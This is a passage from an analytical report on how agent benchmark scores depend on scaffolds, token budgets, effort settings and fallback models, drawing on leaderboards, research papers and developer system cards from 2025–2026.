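the model's score in that scaffold on the test tasks. The comparison is fair only if they tune on separate tasks, allow equal budgets, put equal effort into each model and record everything they tried.

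Choosing a scaffold counts as tuning, even if testers don't change its code. If they run ten scaffolds on the test tasks and report only the highest score, part of that score is probably luck. The International Network calls tuning on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using a few tasks for initial exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation.

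This makes the final score less precise, because a benchmark with 500 tasks would use only 100 to 150 of them in the final evaluation. For a model that solves 75% of tasks, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) would rise from about 1.9 percentage points to between 3.5 and 4.3. Many gaps on current leaderboards are smaller than that. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark can reserve a bigger share for the final evaluation.

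The budget has to cover everything the scaffold uses, including any calls to other models. If a scaffold makes five attempts and keeps the best one, all five should count toward the budget.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones do, so the gap between two models depends partly on the budget testers set. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, but on the medical benchmark HealthBench every model leveled off within its usual budget. The institute now tests leading models at several budgets. A best-of-several comparison could do the same and choose the best scaffold at each budget, since Gundlach and colleagues see some evidence that different scaffolds work best at different budgets.

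Equal effort is harder to define. At the least, testers should try the same candidate scaffolds with every model and allow the same number of rounds of tuning. They also need to connect to each model through a suitable interface. Epoch AI cites a report from the developer MiniMax that its model's performance on tau-bench, which simulates conversations with customers, differed by 23 percentage points between MiniMax's own interface and the standard one. OpenAI's models reportedly gained at most 3% on SWE-bench Verified from the company's newer interface. A tester who spent equal time on both developers' models but used the standard interface throughout could badly underestimate MiniMax's.

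Testers could also define equal effort by METR's stopping rule, working on each model until they have dealt with its five most important causes of failure. A difficult model would then get more hours than an easy one, but both would meet the same standard.

Finally, testers should list every scaffold and setting they tried, and explain why they discarded the ones they did not use. Without this list, a reader cannot tell whether a score is the best of three attempts or the best of forty, or whether the model in second place got the same treatment.

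### Tuning to the benchmark

The main objection, which underlies Epoch AI's warning, is that tuning a scaffold to a model can easily become tuning it to the benchmark. Suppose a tester notices that a model often submits code without running the tests, and adds a reminder to the prompt. The score rises, and the reminder would probably help with most programming work. Then the tester adds hints about SymPy, the algebra library from the earlier example, and the score rises again. The second change helps only with SymPy, but a reader who sees only the final percentage can't distinguish the two gains. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the specialist scaffolds in their data improved accuracy, but warn that these may be fitted too closely to their benchmarks to work well elsewhere.

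Tuning also favors developers that spend more. A large developer can pay engineers to test dozens of scaffolds, while a small one may have to rely on whatever outsiders try. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to become more expensive as companies use more computing power to improve them. They also speculate that large developers will benefit from training a model and its scaffold together. As a result, one of two equally capable models could score higher simply because its developer searched longer for a good scaffold.

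In safety testing, however, a developer can have an incentive to get a lower score. Under the European Commission's Code, a developer can avoid independent external evaluation of a new model if the model is at least as safe as an accepted reference model. One of several conditions is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, which is easier to meet if the developer puts little effort into eliciting the new model's capabilities.

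Those who favor reporting the best scaffold known reply that testing on held-out tasks and disclosing the effort spent on the scaffold limit these problems. If the test set contains no SymPy tasks, the hints will raise the development score but not the final one. When METR measured how much its own elicitation had improved GPT-4 agents, it used new tasks that had not informed its work on the scaffold.

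Held-out tasks help only if they differ enough from the development tasks. SWE-bench's tasks come from so few projects that a random split would put SymPy tasks in both sets, and the hints would raise both scores. Testers would have to hold out whole projects. Anyone can also look at the test tasks in a public benchmark. Private tasks are safer, and METR uses some, but to keep them private it needs model providers that do not retain its data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST started a program in July 2026 to test models on data they have not seen, although it begins with models that interpret images rather than with agents.

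Disclosure helps less when testers put more effort into one model than another. If they report forty rounds of tuning for one model and two for the other, readers know to distrust the gap between the scores, but they still don't know what the second model would have scored after forty. A second team, as METR suggests, would provide better evidence, although someone would have to pay for the extra work. If that team could quickly raise the lower score, the first comparison was unfair.

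Unequal spending on scaffolds can put the wrong model first in a ranking, but it matters less when the score is used to warn of dangerous capabilities. Safety evaluators need to know that a model can carry out a dangerous task even if only a very well-funded group can get it to do so.

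## The case for crediting the model and scaffold together

A third view is that testers should credit the model and scaffold together, because no model completes an agentic task without a scaffold. On this view, the score belongs to the whole agent system, so it is wrong to list it under the model's name alone, whether testers ran every model in a common scaffold or searched for each model's best one.

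Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue for this view in detail. They do not object to comparing models, but consider comparisons on long tasks invalid unless the testers disclose the scaffold.

### The scaffold as a controller

The argument comes from control theory, the engineering of self-correcting systems. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature by measuring the temperature and reacting to it, which a more powerful heater alone would not do. In an agent system, the model acts and the scaffold is the controller, which determines what the model sees after each action and what happens when something goes wrong.

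Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that three properties of this loop decide whether a long run succeeds:

- Stability. Let V(sₜ) be the distance between the state at step t and a finished task. A run is stable if the expected distance never grows, so E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ] ≤ V(sₜ).
- Context drift, δₜ = D_KL(pₜ ‖ p₀). This is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, applied here to the contents of the model's context at step t and at the start.
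- Control lag, τ = t_c − t_d, the number of steps between the scaffold detecting a fault and the model receiving a correction. If the scaffold detects a crashed test at step 12 and the model learns of it at step 15, the model has worked for three steps on a false belief.

The theory holds that a better model makes fewer mistakes but does not change how the scaffold responds to them. This seems too strong. A model with a command line can rerun a failed command or save notes to a file for later, even if the scaffold has no recovery or memory features. mini-SWE-agent has almost no such features, and the leading models still solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified in it. The theory explains why a scaffold can matter as much as a model, but measurements are needed to show how often it does.

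Zhang, Xu and colleagues agree that the question is empirical. They limit their thesis to long tasks and models of similar ability, and they say a crossed experiment could refute it by showing more variation between models than between scaffolds. In their own small experiment, scaffolds made the bigger difference. They also admit to a circularity, because they used a public leaderboard to find models of similar ability, and its scores already mix the effects of models and scaffolds.

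### Splitting the variation in scores

To separate these effects, Zhang, Xu and colleagues split the variance of the scores into three parts:

Var(B) = Var_M(E_H[B]) + Var_H(E_M[B]) + Var(interaction).

In the notation used earlier for a common scaffold, Var(B) = Var(m) + Var(h) + Var(i). Var(m) is the variance of the models' averages, each taken over all scaffolds, and Var(h) is the variance of the scaffolds' averages, each taken over all models.

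An invented example with two models and two scaffolds shows how it works.

| | H₁ | H₂ | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| M₂ | 58 | 76 | 67 |
| Scaffold's average | 59 | 73 | 66 |

The models' averages are each 1 point from the overall average of 66, so their variance is 1. The scaffolds' averages are each 7 points away, so their variance is 49. If these were the only effects, M₁ would score 66 − 1 − 7 = 58 in H₁, but it scores 60. Each of the four scores is 2 points above or below the value calculated this way, so the interaction variance is 4. The three variances add up to 54, the variance of the four scores.

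In this example, the ranking reverses between H₁, where M₁ wins, and H₂, where it loses, because the 2-point interaction is larger than the 1-point difference between each model and the average. Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out more generally that a ranking describes the models themselves only if the interaction is small compared with the variation between models.

The paper also defines two simpler quantities: HV(M), the variance of one model's scores across scaffolds, and MV(H), the variance of the models' scores in one scaffold. In the example, HV averages 53 and MV averages 5, a ratio of 10.6. Both averages include the interaction variance of 4 (49 + 4 and 1 + 4). Readers need to know which ratio is reported, because dividing the variance of the scaffolds' averages by the variance of the models' averages leaves out the interaction and gives 49.

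The result also depends on which scaffolds the testers choose. Testing three near-copies of one scaffold would make scaffolds look unimportant, while including a single broken one would make them look decisive. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure how different two scaffolds are.

### Two valid ways to compare models

Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two protocols. Testers can run every model in one disclosed scaffold, which gives a clean ranking for that scaffold only, or use a crossed design and report how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

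The smallest valid crossed design runs two models with each of two scaffolds and keeps the task order, environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules the same across all runs. The scaffolds have to differ in a way that should affect the run, such as how they compress old messages or report tool errors, so a cosmetic change to the prompt would not count.

Alongside the headline scores, the testers report HV for each model, MV for each scaffold, the ratio of their averages and the number of ranking reversals. They also report a statistic called partial eta squared:

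η²ₚ = SS_interaction / (SS_interaction + SS_error).

SS stands for sum of squares, a measure of variation. The statistic is the share of the variation left after subtracting the general effects of the models and scaffolds that comes from their interaction rather than from chance. Separating interaction from chance requires repeated measurements of each model-scaffold pair. The statistic tends to be too high in small grids, and a high value does not guarantee that the models' ranking reverses, because a scaffold may only widen the better model's lead.

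Other researchers have used crossed designs. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) introduces Corral, which runs each model in each scaffold on a fixed set of tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) uses the same design on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench, with four scaffolds, three models and 15 tasks for each pair. The scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variation and the model for 0.8%. The interaction between the two, differences between tasks, and chance accounted for more than 95%, so a grid this small is weak evidence about either factor.

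### What testers should disclose

Both protocols require testers to describe the scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a seven-layer disclosure card and fill it in for the most elaborate scaffold in their experiment.

| Layer | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the system runs, file and network access, time and step limits | Docker container; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
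| Tool | Tools, their descriptions and error messages | Tools relevant to the task; structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, ordering, summaries, retrieval and memory | 32,000 tokens; summarizes old steps and retrieves the five most relevant |
| Scheduling | The loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation and rollback | Three attempts; can go back three checkpoints |
| Observability | Logs, checkpoints and whether others can audit failures | Full logs; ten checkpoints kept |
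| Verification | Parsing, self-checks, tests and validation of the final patch | Self-checks; detection of anomalies; full output validation |
| Governance | Permissions, side effects, secrets and human approval | Mainly a list of permitted tools |

If the same model gets different scores in two systems, readers can compare the cards to find where the scaffolds differ. If several layers differ, testers would have to change one layer at a time to find out which one caused the gap.

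The card has no field for model settings such as reasoning effort, which can matter a great deal, as the *Claw-Eval* results showed. Testers would have to list those settings separately. Disclosure also does not prevent a developer from trying forty scaffolds and reporting only the one that scores highest, a problem that Zhang, Xu and colleagues leave open.

In *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) ask that each benchmark submission identify the model, the scaffold's version, the environment and the dataset's version, and include at least one comparison that changes something other than the model. If a developer runs its model in a second scaffold, readers can see how much that model's score depends on the scaffold. But with only one model, they cannot tell whether the second scaffold is better in general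 or just suits that model.

Gorinova and colleagues at the software company Tessl also think benchmarks test too small a unit. In their system, NS2, one agent splits a requested feature into smaller jobs, others write the code, and further agents review and test it. A model and its scaffold are only one component of such a system, and a single score for the whole does not show which component to fix. They draw a comparison with software testing, where developers test each part separately as well as the finished program.

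Their main evidence about scaffolds comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a scaffold called ForgeCode. The model cannot explain this spread, but the scaffold may not explain all of it. Version 2.1 of the benchmark fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had allowed too little time or memory for valid solutions to finish. According to Snorkel AI's page on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 4.6 then gained 12.1 points in Claude Code but only 0.9 in Terminus 2. Claude Code went from about 5 points behind Terminus 2 to about 6 points ahead, so the flawed tasks may have hurt Claude Code more.

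*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* divides an agent system's performance among the model, the scaffold and the world. A system may do better because of its workspace and the knowledge it can reach, not because its model has improved. The paper also provides a template for reporting information about identity, policy, budget and trace. It applies the division and the template to public reports of AI systems solving open mathematical problems, where a system may depend heavily on a proof checker and on someone or something breaking the problem into steps. Many benchmarks give every system the same environment, but reports about open problems lack this control. The paper found that the reports lacked information needed to separate the model's contribution from the environment's.

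### HAL's three axes

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) puts the idea into practice by treating models, scaffolds and benchmarks as three separate axes. It reports 21,730 runs of 9 models on 9 benchmarks, covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000.

Earlier results offered little to compare, because only two of the nine benchmarks had a scaffold that anyone had run with four or more of the listed models.

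HAL's test runner accepts any scaffold that provides one simple Python function that takes tasks and returns answers, so testers can change the scaffold without rebuilding the benchmark. But HAL is still far from a full crossed design, because most of its benchmarks have one usable scaffold and only three have two. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard a scaffold for tau-bench after finding that its prompt included examples from the benchmark itself, which meant its scores didn't reflect a better model or a better way of working.

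Cost makes the gaps hard to fill. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark, Online Mind2Web, would cost about $20,000, and they left it out. Zhang, Xu and colleagues spent much less, about $216, on a grid of three models and three scaffolds, running 100 coding tasks twice for each pair.

HAL's main charts plot accuracy against cost, with a line called the Pareto frontier marking the best available trade-offs. A system is on the frontier if no other system, or mixture of systems, gives higher accuracy for the same money. Mixtures count because a company could send 30% of its tasks to one system and 70% to another. The most expensive model reached the frontier on only one of the nine benchmarks.

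On Online Mind2Web, running GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and running Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two points. A ranking by accuracy alone would hide this ninefold difference in cost, and neither the model nor the scaffold is solely responsible for it. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the scaffold altered a model's pass rate by at most 8 points but changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

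### Boards that rank pairs

Terminal-Bench has ranked scaffold-model pairs from the beginning. Its launch announcement gave results for "agent-model combinations", and each row of the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 board names the scaffold, then the model. The same model can have several rows. In the July 2026 version, the first row listed Codex CLI, followed by GPT-5.5.

This format can also serve people who want to compare models. Terminal-Bench's *Submitting to the Leaderboard*, written for an early version, recommends the developers' own scaffold, Terminus, to anyone who wants to evaluate a model rather than an agent. Readers can filter the 2.1 leaderboard to show only Terminus 2 entries, which gives them a ranking of models using the same scaffold.

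People tend to leave out the scaffold when they repeat benchmark results. In the announcement of Terminal-Bench 3.0, a chart labels the top result "GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex)", but the text credits the result of about 34% to "the best models". Epoch AI's leaderboard lists only the highest-scoring model and scaffold pair for each model version. People then treat the pair's score as the model's, without the separate tuning tasks or equal effort that a fair search for the best scaffold would need.

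Snorkel AI, which helps fund Terminal-Bench, has a leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.0 with columns for the model, reasoning effort and scaffold, in that order. Each model has one row, usually in its native scaffold, and the chart above the table lists only model names. Most readers will probably take the leaderboard for a ranking of models.

The board also lists tokens and cost, which can change how a reader judges the ranking. In October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was second with 61.8% and GPT-6.1 Sol was fourth with 58.2%, each with a margin of error of about three points. The full run cost about $7,300 for Sonnet 5.5 and $600 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

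Leaderboards generally lack a column for the scaffold's version. SWE-bench's bash-only board has one, but it covers a single scaffold. Without the version, two results with the same labels may come from different systems. Snorkel AI's page on version 2.1 has two tables that list Gemini 3.1 Pro in Terminus 2, one with a score of 65.6% and the other with 70.7%. Chance could account for some of the difference, but readers can't check whether the scaffold or its settings also changed.

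Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, states the policy explicitly in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*: "Each public row is an agent variant, not a model." A different reasoning setting gets its own row. Version 2.1 of the index, from November 2026, is the plain average of three benchmarks, which cover changes to real software projects, command-line work and questions about existing code. The benchmarks have 322 tasks in total, and every system attempts each task three times.

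A model's name can be an inadequate label for a score on the index. When a model refuses a task on safety grounds, some coding agents switch to another model, often a less capable one, which finishes the work. Under the index's rules, Artificial Analysis scores these attempts like any others, so part of the score then reflects a second model's work and the scaffold's ability to switch models.

Artificial Analysis' front page, *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, first shows the overall index and then a chart of the index against cost per task. Token use, running time, refusals and cheating appear further down. The page also has a section for comparing scaffolds. In July, the Spanish version, *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*, compared Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Cursor CLI and OpenCode. The current method uses two models, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, which moves it closer to a crossed design,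 but in late November the front page still marked the comparison as coming soon.

A leaderboard that uses the same scaffold for every model can still label each row as a model and scaffold pair. Vals AI names the scaffold beside each model on its Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, even though the leading rows all use Terminus 2. The label is easy to add and reminds readers that the ranking depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

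### Predicting a score in a new scaffold

If a score belongs to one pair of model and scaffold, it is unclear how well it predicts the performance of an untested pair. A company choosing a model for its own software faces this problem, because no leaderboard includes its scaffold.

Defenders of the view can reply that crossed designs estimate exactly what the company needs. If several models have run in several scaffolds, the best simple prediction for an untested pair is

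predicted B(M, H) = a + m(M) + h(H),

and the interaction is the error. In the invented example above, with an interaction variance of 4, the typical error would be √4 = 2 points. This requires scores for the model in other scaffolds and for other models in the new scaffold. If nobody has tested any model in the new scaffold, its general effect is unknown as well, and the typical error rises to √53, or about 7 points. The 53 is the average HV, so the variance that Zhang, Xu and colleagues want testers to report also measures how badly such a prediction is likely to miss. That holds only if the new scaffold resembles the ones in the grid, and a real grid would need many more pairs to estimate the error well.

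A table on Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 page allows a rough test on real scores. It gives scores for seven models, each in both Terminus 2 and its native scaffold.

| Model | Terminus 2 | Native scaffold | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 68.5% | 79.1% | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.8% | 77.3% | +22.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 36.9% | 66.1% | +29.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.8% | 70.1% | +6.3 |
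| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5% | 58.5% | +7.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 67.1% | −3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.2% | 56.9% | +2.7 |

Predicting that a model will score the same in its native scaffold as in Terminus 2 gives an average error of 11.7 points. Adding the average difference between the two scaffolds for the other six models reduces the error only to 10.1 points. Taking that average from only the other models by the same developer reduces it to 6.4 points.

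It makes sense that the developer matters, since Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI are different products and each company's models share one of them. HAL found a similar pattern on web tasks, where Claude models did better in BrowserUse and OpenAI's in SeeAct. But gains for the three OpenAI models in the table ranged from 10.6 to 29.2 points, even though all three ran in the same two scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that a scaffold can help some models a lot but do little for others, or even lower their performance.

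Broader predictions may be easier. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied 260 configurations and built a statistical model that accounts for the AI model's capability, the task and how the agents coordinate. The statistical model picked the best way to coordinate for 87% of held-out configurations, though choosing among a few options is less demanding than predicting a score. Some scaffold weaknesses also carry over across models. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, OpenCode tended to get stuck in idle loops and run out of time with both models tested.

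A company could use results like these to rule out weak candidates and anticipate how a scaffold will fail. But when predictions are off by 6 points or more, the company cannot choose reliably between two closely matched models without running both in its own scaffold.

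## What developers' system cards report

Many of the scores people quote come from developers. They usually publish a new model with a launch post, which has tables of benchmark results, and a system card, which describes the tests they ran before release and the safeguards they added. Each developer chooses the scaffold, effort level and budget for its own scores, and decides whether to report those choices in the table, in a note or not at all.

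### Tables and notes

OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares up to six models on 40 measures. The columns are labeled only with model names. Below the tables, OpenAI explains that each score is the highest the model achieved at any effort level. OpenAI ran its own models in a research environment or through its API (the interface for developers), where prompts and tools can differ from those in ChatGPT. Numbered notes add details for particular rows.

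Anthropic followed a different rule in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Digital Applied (2026), each Claude score is an average of five trials at maximum effort, unless Anthropic notes an exception. Anthropic took rival models' scores from their developers' cards and did not rerun those models. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists mini-SWE-agent as the scaffold for the Claude models.

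| Result | Scaffold | Effort, limits and runs | Rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | mini-SWE-agent | Maximum effort; average of five trials | Copied, unless noted |
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Not stated | Best effort level; limits and runs not stated | Source not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI's own (in a note) | Best effort level | Source not stated |
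| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld 2.0 | Official settings for Claude (in a note) | Best effort level | Benchmark's authors ran Claude (in a note) |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierCode 1.1 | Prompt similar to part of Codex's (in a note) | Best effort level | Source not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, ExploitGym | Not stated | No six-hour limit for OpenAI's models (in a note) | Fable scores come from Mythos (in a note) |

The Terminal-Bench 4.0 row is the hardest to interpret because a reader can't tell whether Claude ran in Claude Code, Terminus 2 or something else. OpenAI reports 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, a lead of about 2 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) independently scored them at 59% and 52%, a lead of about 7 points, which suggests that the missing details did not favor OpenAI.

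Reporting a model's highest score across effort levels tends to raise the score slightly, just as picking the best of several scaffolds does. Suppose a model performs equally well at four effort levels, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the four results will be about 2 points too high on average. If every model in the table had four tries, this bias would largely cancel out. But a developer that compares its own best of four results with a rival's single average gives itself a small advantage.

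Fixing the effort level can make a score too low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally reported that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at "max" effort, but a correction changed this to "high". Testing only at "max" would have missed the model's best result.

Developers also correct the settings they report. Six days after publishing the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) replaced "a 1M token limit" in one section with "an unlimited token budget". This changed b in the notation B(M, H, b) but not M or H, and anyone who had already copied the result would have recorded the wrong budget. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists revised results on the medical benchmark HealthBench, which OpenAI had run with a misconfiguration. OpenAI also warns that comparison values for older models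 may come from later versions of those models and so may differ from the values at launch.

### Rows that mix scaffolds or limits

Even two models from the same developer may not have run under the same conditions. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn to solve unfamiliar game-like puzzles. OpenAI's launch table lists GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%. According to a note, Astra ran in OpenAI's own scaffold, with two settings changed to better match real-world performance. Sol's score comes from the official scaffold, where, The Decoder reports, Sol loses its reasoning after every action.

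ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tested Astra both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard scaffold, where a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. If the standard scaffold did not change between the Sol and Astra tests, the comparable improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a large gain, but more than a third of the difference in OpenAI's table would then be due to something other than the change of model.

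OpenAI knew how much the two settings mattered. In July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about their effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's position is that a benchmark never measures only the model. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. The launch table has only Astra's higher score, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that both scores were public on launch day.

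A limit on turns can distort a table row in the same way. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. On a version that OpenAI built from recent vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, a sevenfold difference. In a note, OpenAI calls Sol's score an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit. At similar settings, Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, which would cut the ratio to about 3.4. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but anyone who copies only the table will repeat the larger difference.

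### GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1

GPT-5.5 has at least seven published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, ranging from 57.3% to 88.0%. Five come from the Terminal-Bench team's leaderboard and Vals AI, both covered earlier, and an R&D World chart that compares OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's. R&D World also reports the other two, both measured with mini-SWE-agent.

| Score | Scaffold | Origin |
|---|---|---|
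| 88.0% | Unspecified | OpenAI, in its GPT-5.6 preview |
| 83.4% | Codex CLI | Terminal-Bench leaderboard |
| About 83% | mini-SWE-agent | Anthropic's own run, according to R&D World |
| About 81% | mini-SWE-agent | Harbor's reproduction, according to R&D World |
| 78.2% | Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench leaderboard |
| 76.4% | Terminus 2 | Vals AI |
| 57.3% | Codex | Vals AI |

The 73.2% that Vals AI published for GPT-5.5 does not belong in the table, because it comes from the older version 2.0.

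The origin of the "about 83%" is uncertain. R&D World attributes it to Anthropic's own run in mini-SWE-agent, but Digital Applied reports that Anthropic generally copied rivals' scores. A second table, from R&D World (2026), lists GPT-5.5 at "83.4 with Codex CLI" and cites OpenAI's launch materials. Anthropic may have made an exception and run GPT-5.5 itself, or the 83 may be the Codex CLI score labeled with the wrong scaffold. Until that is settled, the 83 is weak evidence of how GPT-5.5 performs in mini-SWE-agent.

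Each score supports a different comparison. The 88.0% can be compared with the scores of the GPT-5.6 models in the same OpenAI preview, provided OpenAI ran them all the same way. The 78.2% can be compared with the scores of other models in Terminus 2 on the same leaderboard, where Claude Fable 5 has 80.4%. The 83.4% is for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's product, and its counterpart is Fable 5's 83.1% in Claude Code. The two Vals AI scores are best compared with other Vals AI scores, because Vals AI's Codex result is so far from the leaderboard's.

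Comparing scores from different scaffolds can change which model appears to lead. Anthropic reports a score of 84.3% for Fable 5. GPT-5.5 appears to lead by 3.7 points using OpenAI's reported score of 88.0%, but it trails by about one to three points using the mini-SWE-agent results of 81% to 83%. R&D World therefore warns that OpenAI's lead over the Claude models narrows or reverses when all models are compared in the same scaffold.

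The scores for Claude Opus 4.8 show that a comparison between models can become outdated within weeks. In late May 2026, Digital Applied (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 78.2% and Opus 4.8 at 74.6%, a lead of 3.6 points for GPT-5.5. Composio's *Claude Opus 4.8 vs. GPT 5.5* gives the same scores and adds that GPT-5.5 reportedly does better in Codex CLI. About two weeks later, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 gave an updated score of 82.7% for Opus 4.8, according to R&D World, which is 8.1 points higher for the same model. Comparing this new score with the old one for GPT-5.5 would put Opus 4.8 ahead by 4.5 points.

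### When a second model does part of the work

Fable 5's score of 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 describes a system with two models. Fable 5 shares its weights (the numbers that training produces) with Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. R&D World reports that safety refusals occurred in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and that Claude Opus 4.8 then took over.

Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on the same benchmark, 3.7 points more than Fable 5's 84.3%. If the two performed equally well whenever Fable 5 did not refuse, the whole gap came from the 20.9% of trials in which it did. Fable 5's success rate in those trials would then have been about 18 points lower than Mythos 5's (3.7 ÷ 0.209). Mythos 5's score is the better measure of the underlying model's ability, while 84.3% is closer to what a customer with access only to Fable 5 can expect.

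Anthropic has kept this arrangement. The *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 generation describes Fable and Mythos as "two configurations" of one model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single underlying model with different safeguards.

Testers have dealt with Fable's refusals in at least four ways:

- They count the work of the fallback model, as Anthropic did on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI did the same when it tested Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, with Claude Opus 5 as the fallback.
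- They use the score of Mythos. OpenAI did this for ExploitGym and for ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a screen.
- They leave the model out, as OpenAI did on three science benchmarks where Fable refused most of the questions.
- They drop the affected tasks.

The last approach appears in the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the model scored 5.5 points more than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional work in many steps. OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's results exclude nine tasks that had involved a fallback model. The two scores therefore cover different tasks, and the exclusion could have raised or lowered Fable 5.2's score, depending on how hard those nine were. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6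 Astra and Fable 5.2 are only 0.3 points apart, and the nine tasks could easily decide which of them ranks higher.

A label that includes the model's settings can prevent much of the confusion. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model as "Max, Default Fallback", so readers see the effort level and how refusals were handled before they reach the score.

### Pro versions and multi-agent modes

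The term "system card" suggests that the document covers more than a model. Developers have interpreted the term differently, and the disagreement became public over OpenAI's "pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer.

When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025 without a new safety assessment, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected. He argued that the whole point of the name "system card" is that the model is not the only thing that matters. He also argued that a developer that skips an assessment because it expects similar results should at least say so.

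Two months later, OpenAI gave a similar reason in its system card for GPT-5. It said that safety results for GPT-5-thinking were strong proxies for the pro version, which adds parallel computation to the same model. The argument has some merit because habits the model learned in training, such as refusing to help with a weapon, should mostly carry over when the weights are the same.

It is weaker for abilities. Suppose that a model solves a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, and that a pro version makes eight independent attempts and can recognize a correct one. Its chance of success is then

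1 − (1 − 0.1)⁸ ≈ 57%.

A test of the standard version would have suggested that the model mostly could not do the task. Eight attempts would not help a model that never solved the task, and would add little for one that almost always did. So the standard version is a good proxy only when the model's success rate is close to zero or close to 100%. Real attempts by one model also tend to fail in similar ways, so the gain from extra attempts is smaller than the formula suggests.

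OpenAI's later system cards differ in whether they cover Pro versions. The GPT-5.4 card did not, but according to 4o4 AI, the GPT-5.5 card describes how OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.5 Pro. Of the two, Brundage's objection applies only to the GPT-5.4 card.

Multi-agent modes differ more from the plain model because they add a way of dividing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra relies on subagents, extra agents that each handle part of a task. R&D World points out that Ultra's Terminal-Bench score is therefore a multi-agent result, even though it appears in the same chart as single-agent scores.

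This matters for safety findings too. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that Sol and its sister model Terra could find vulnerabilities but could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. A negative finding like this might be less likely than a positive one to hold for a team of agents. To apply the finding to Ultra, a reader would need to know that OpenAI had run the same tests in that mode.

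Anthropic has reported single-agent and multi-agent results separately on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. R&D World lists these scores:

| Model | Single agent | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |

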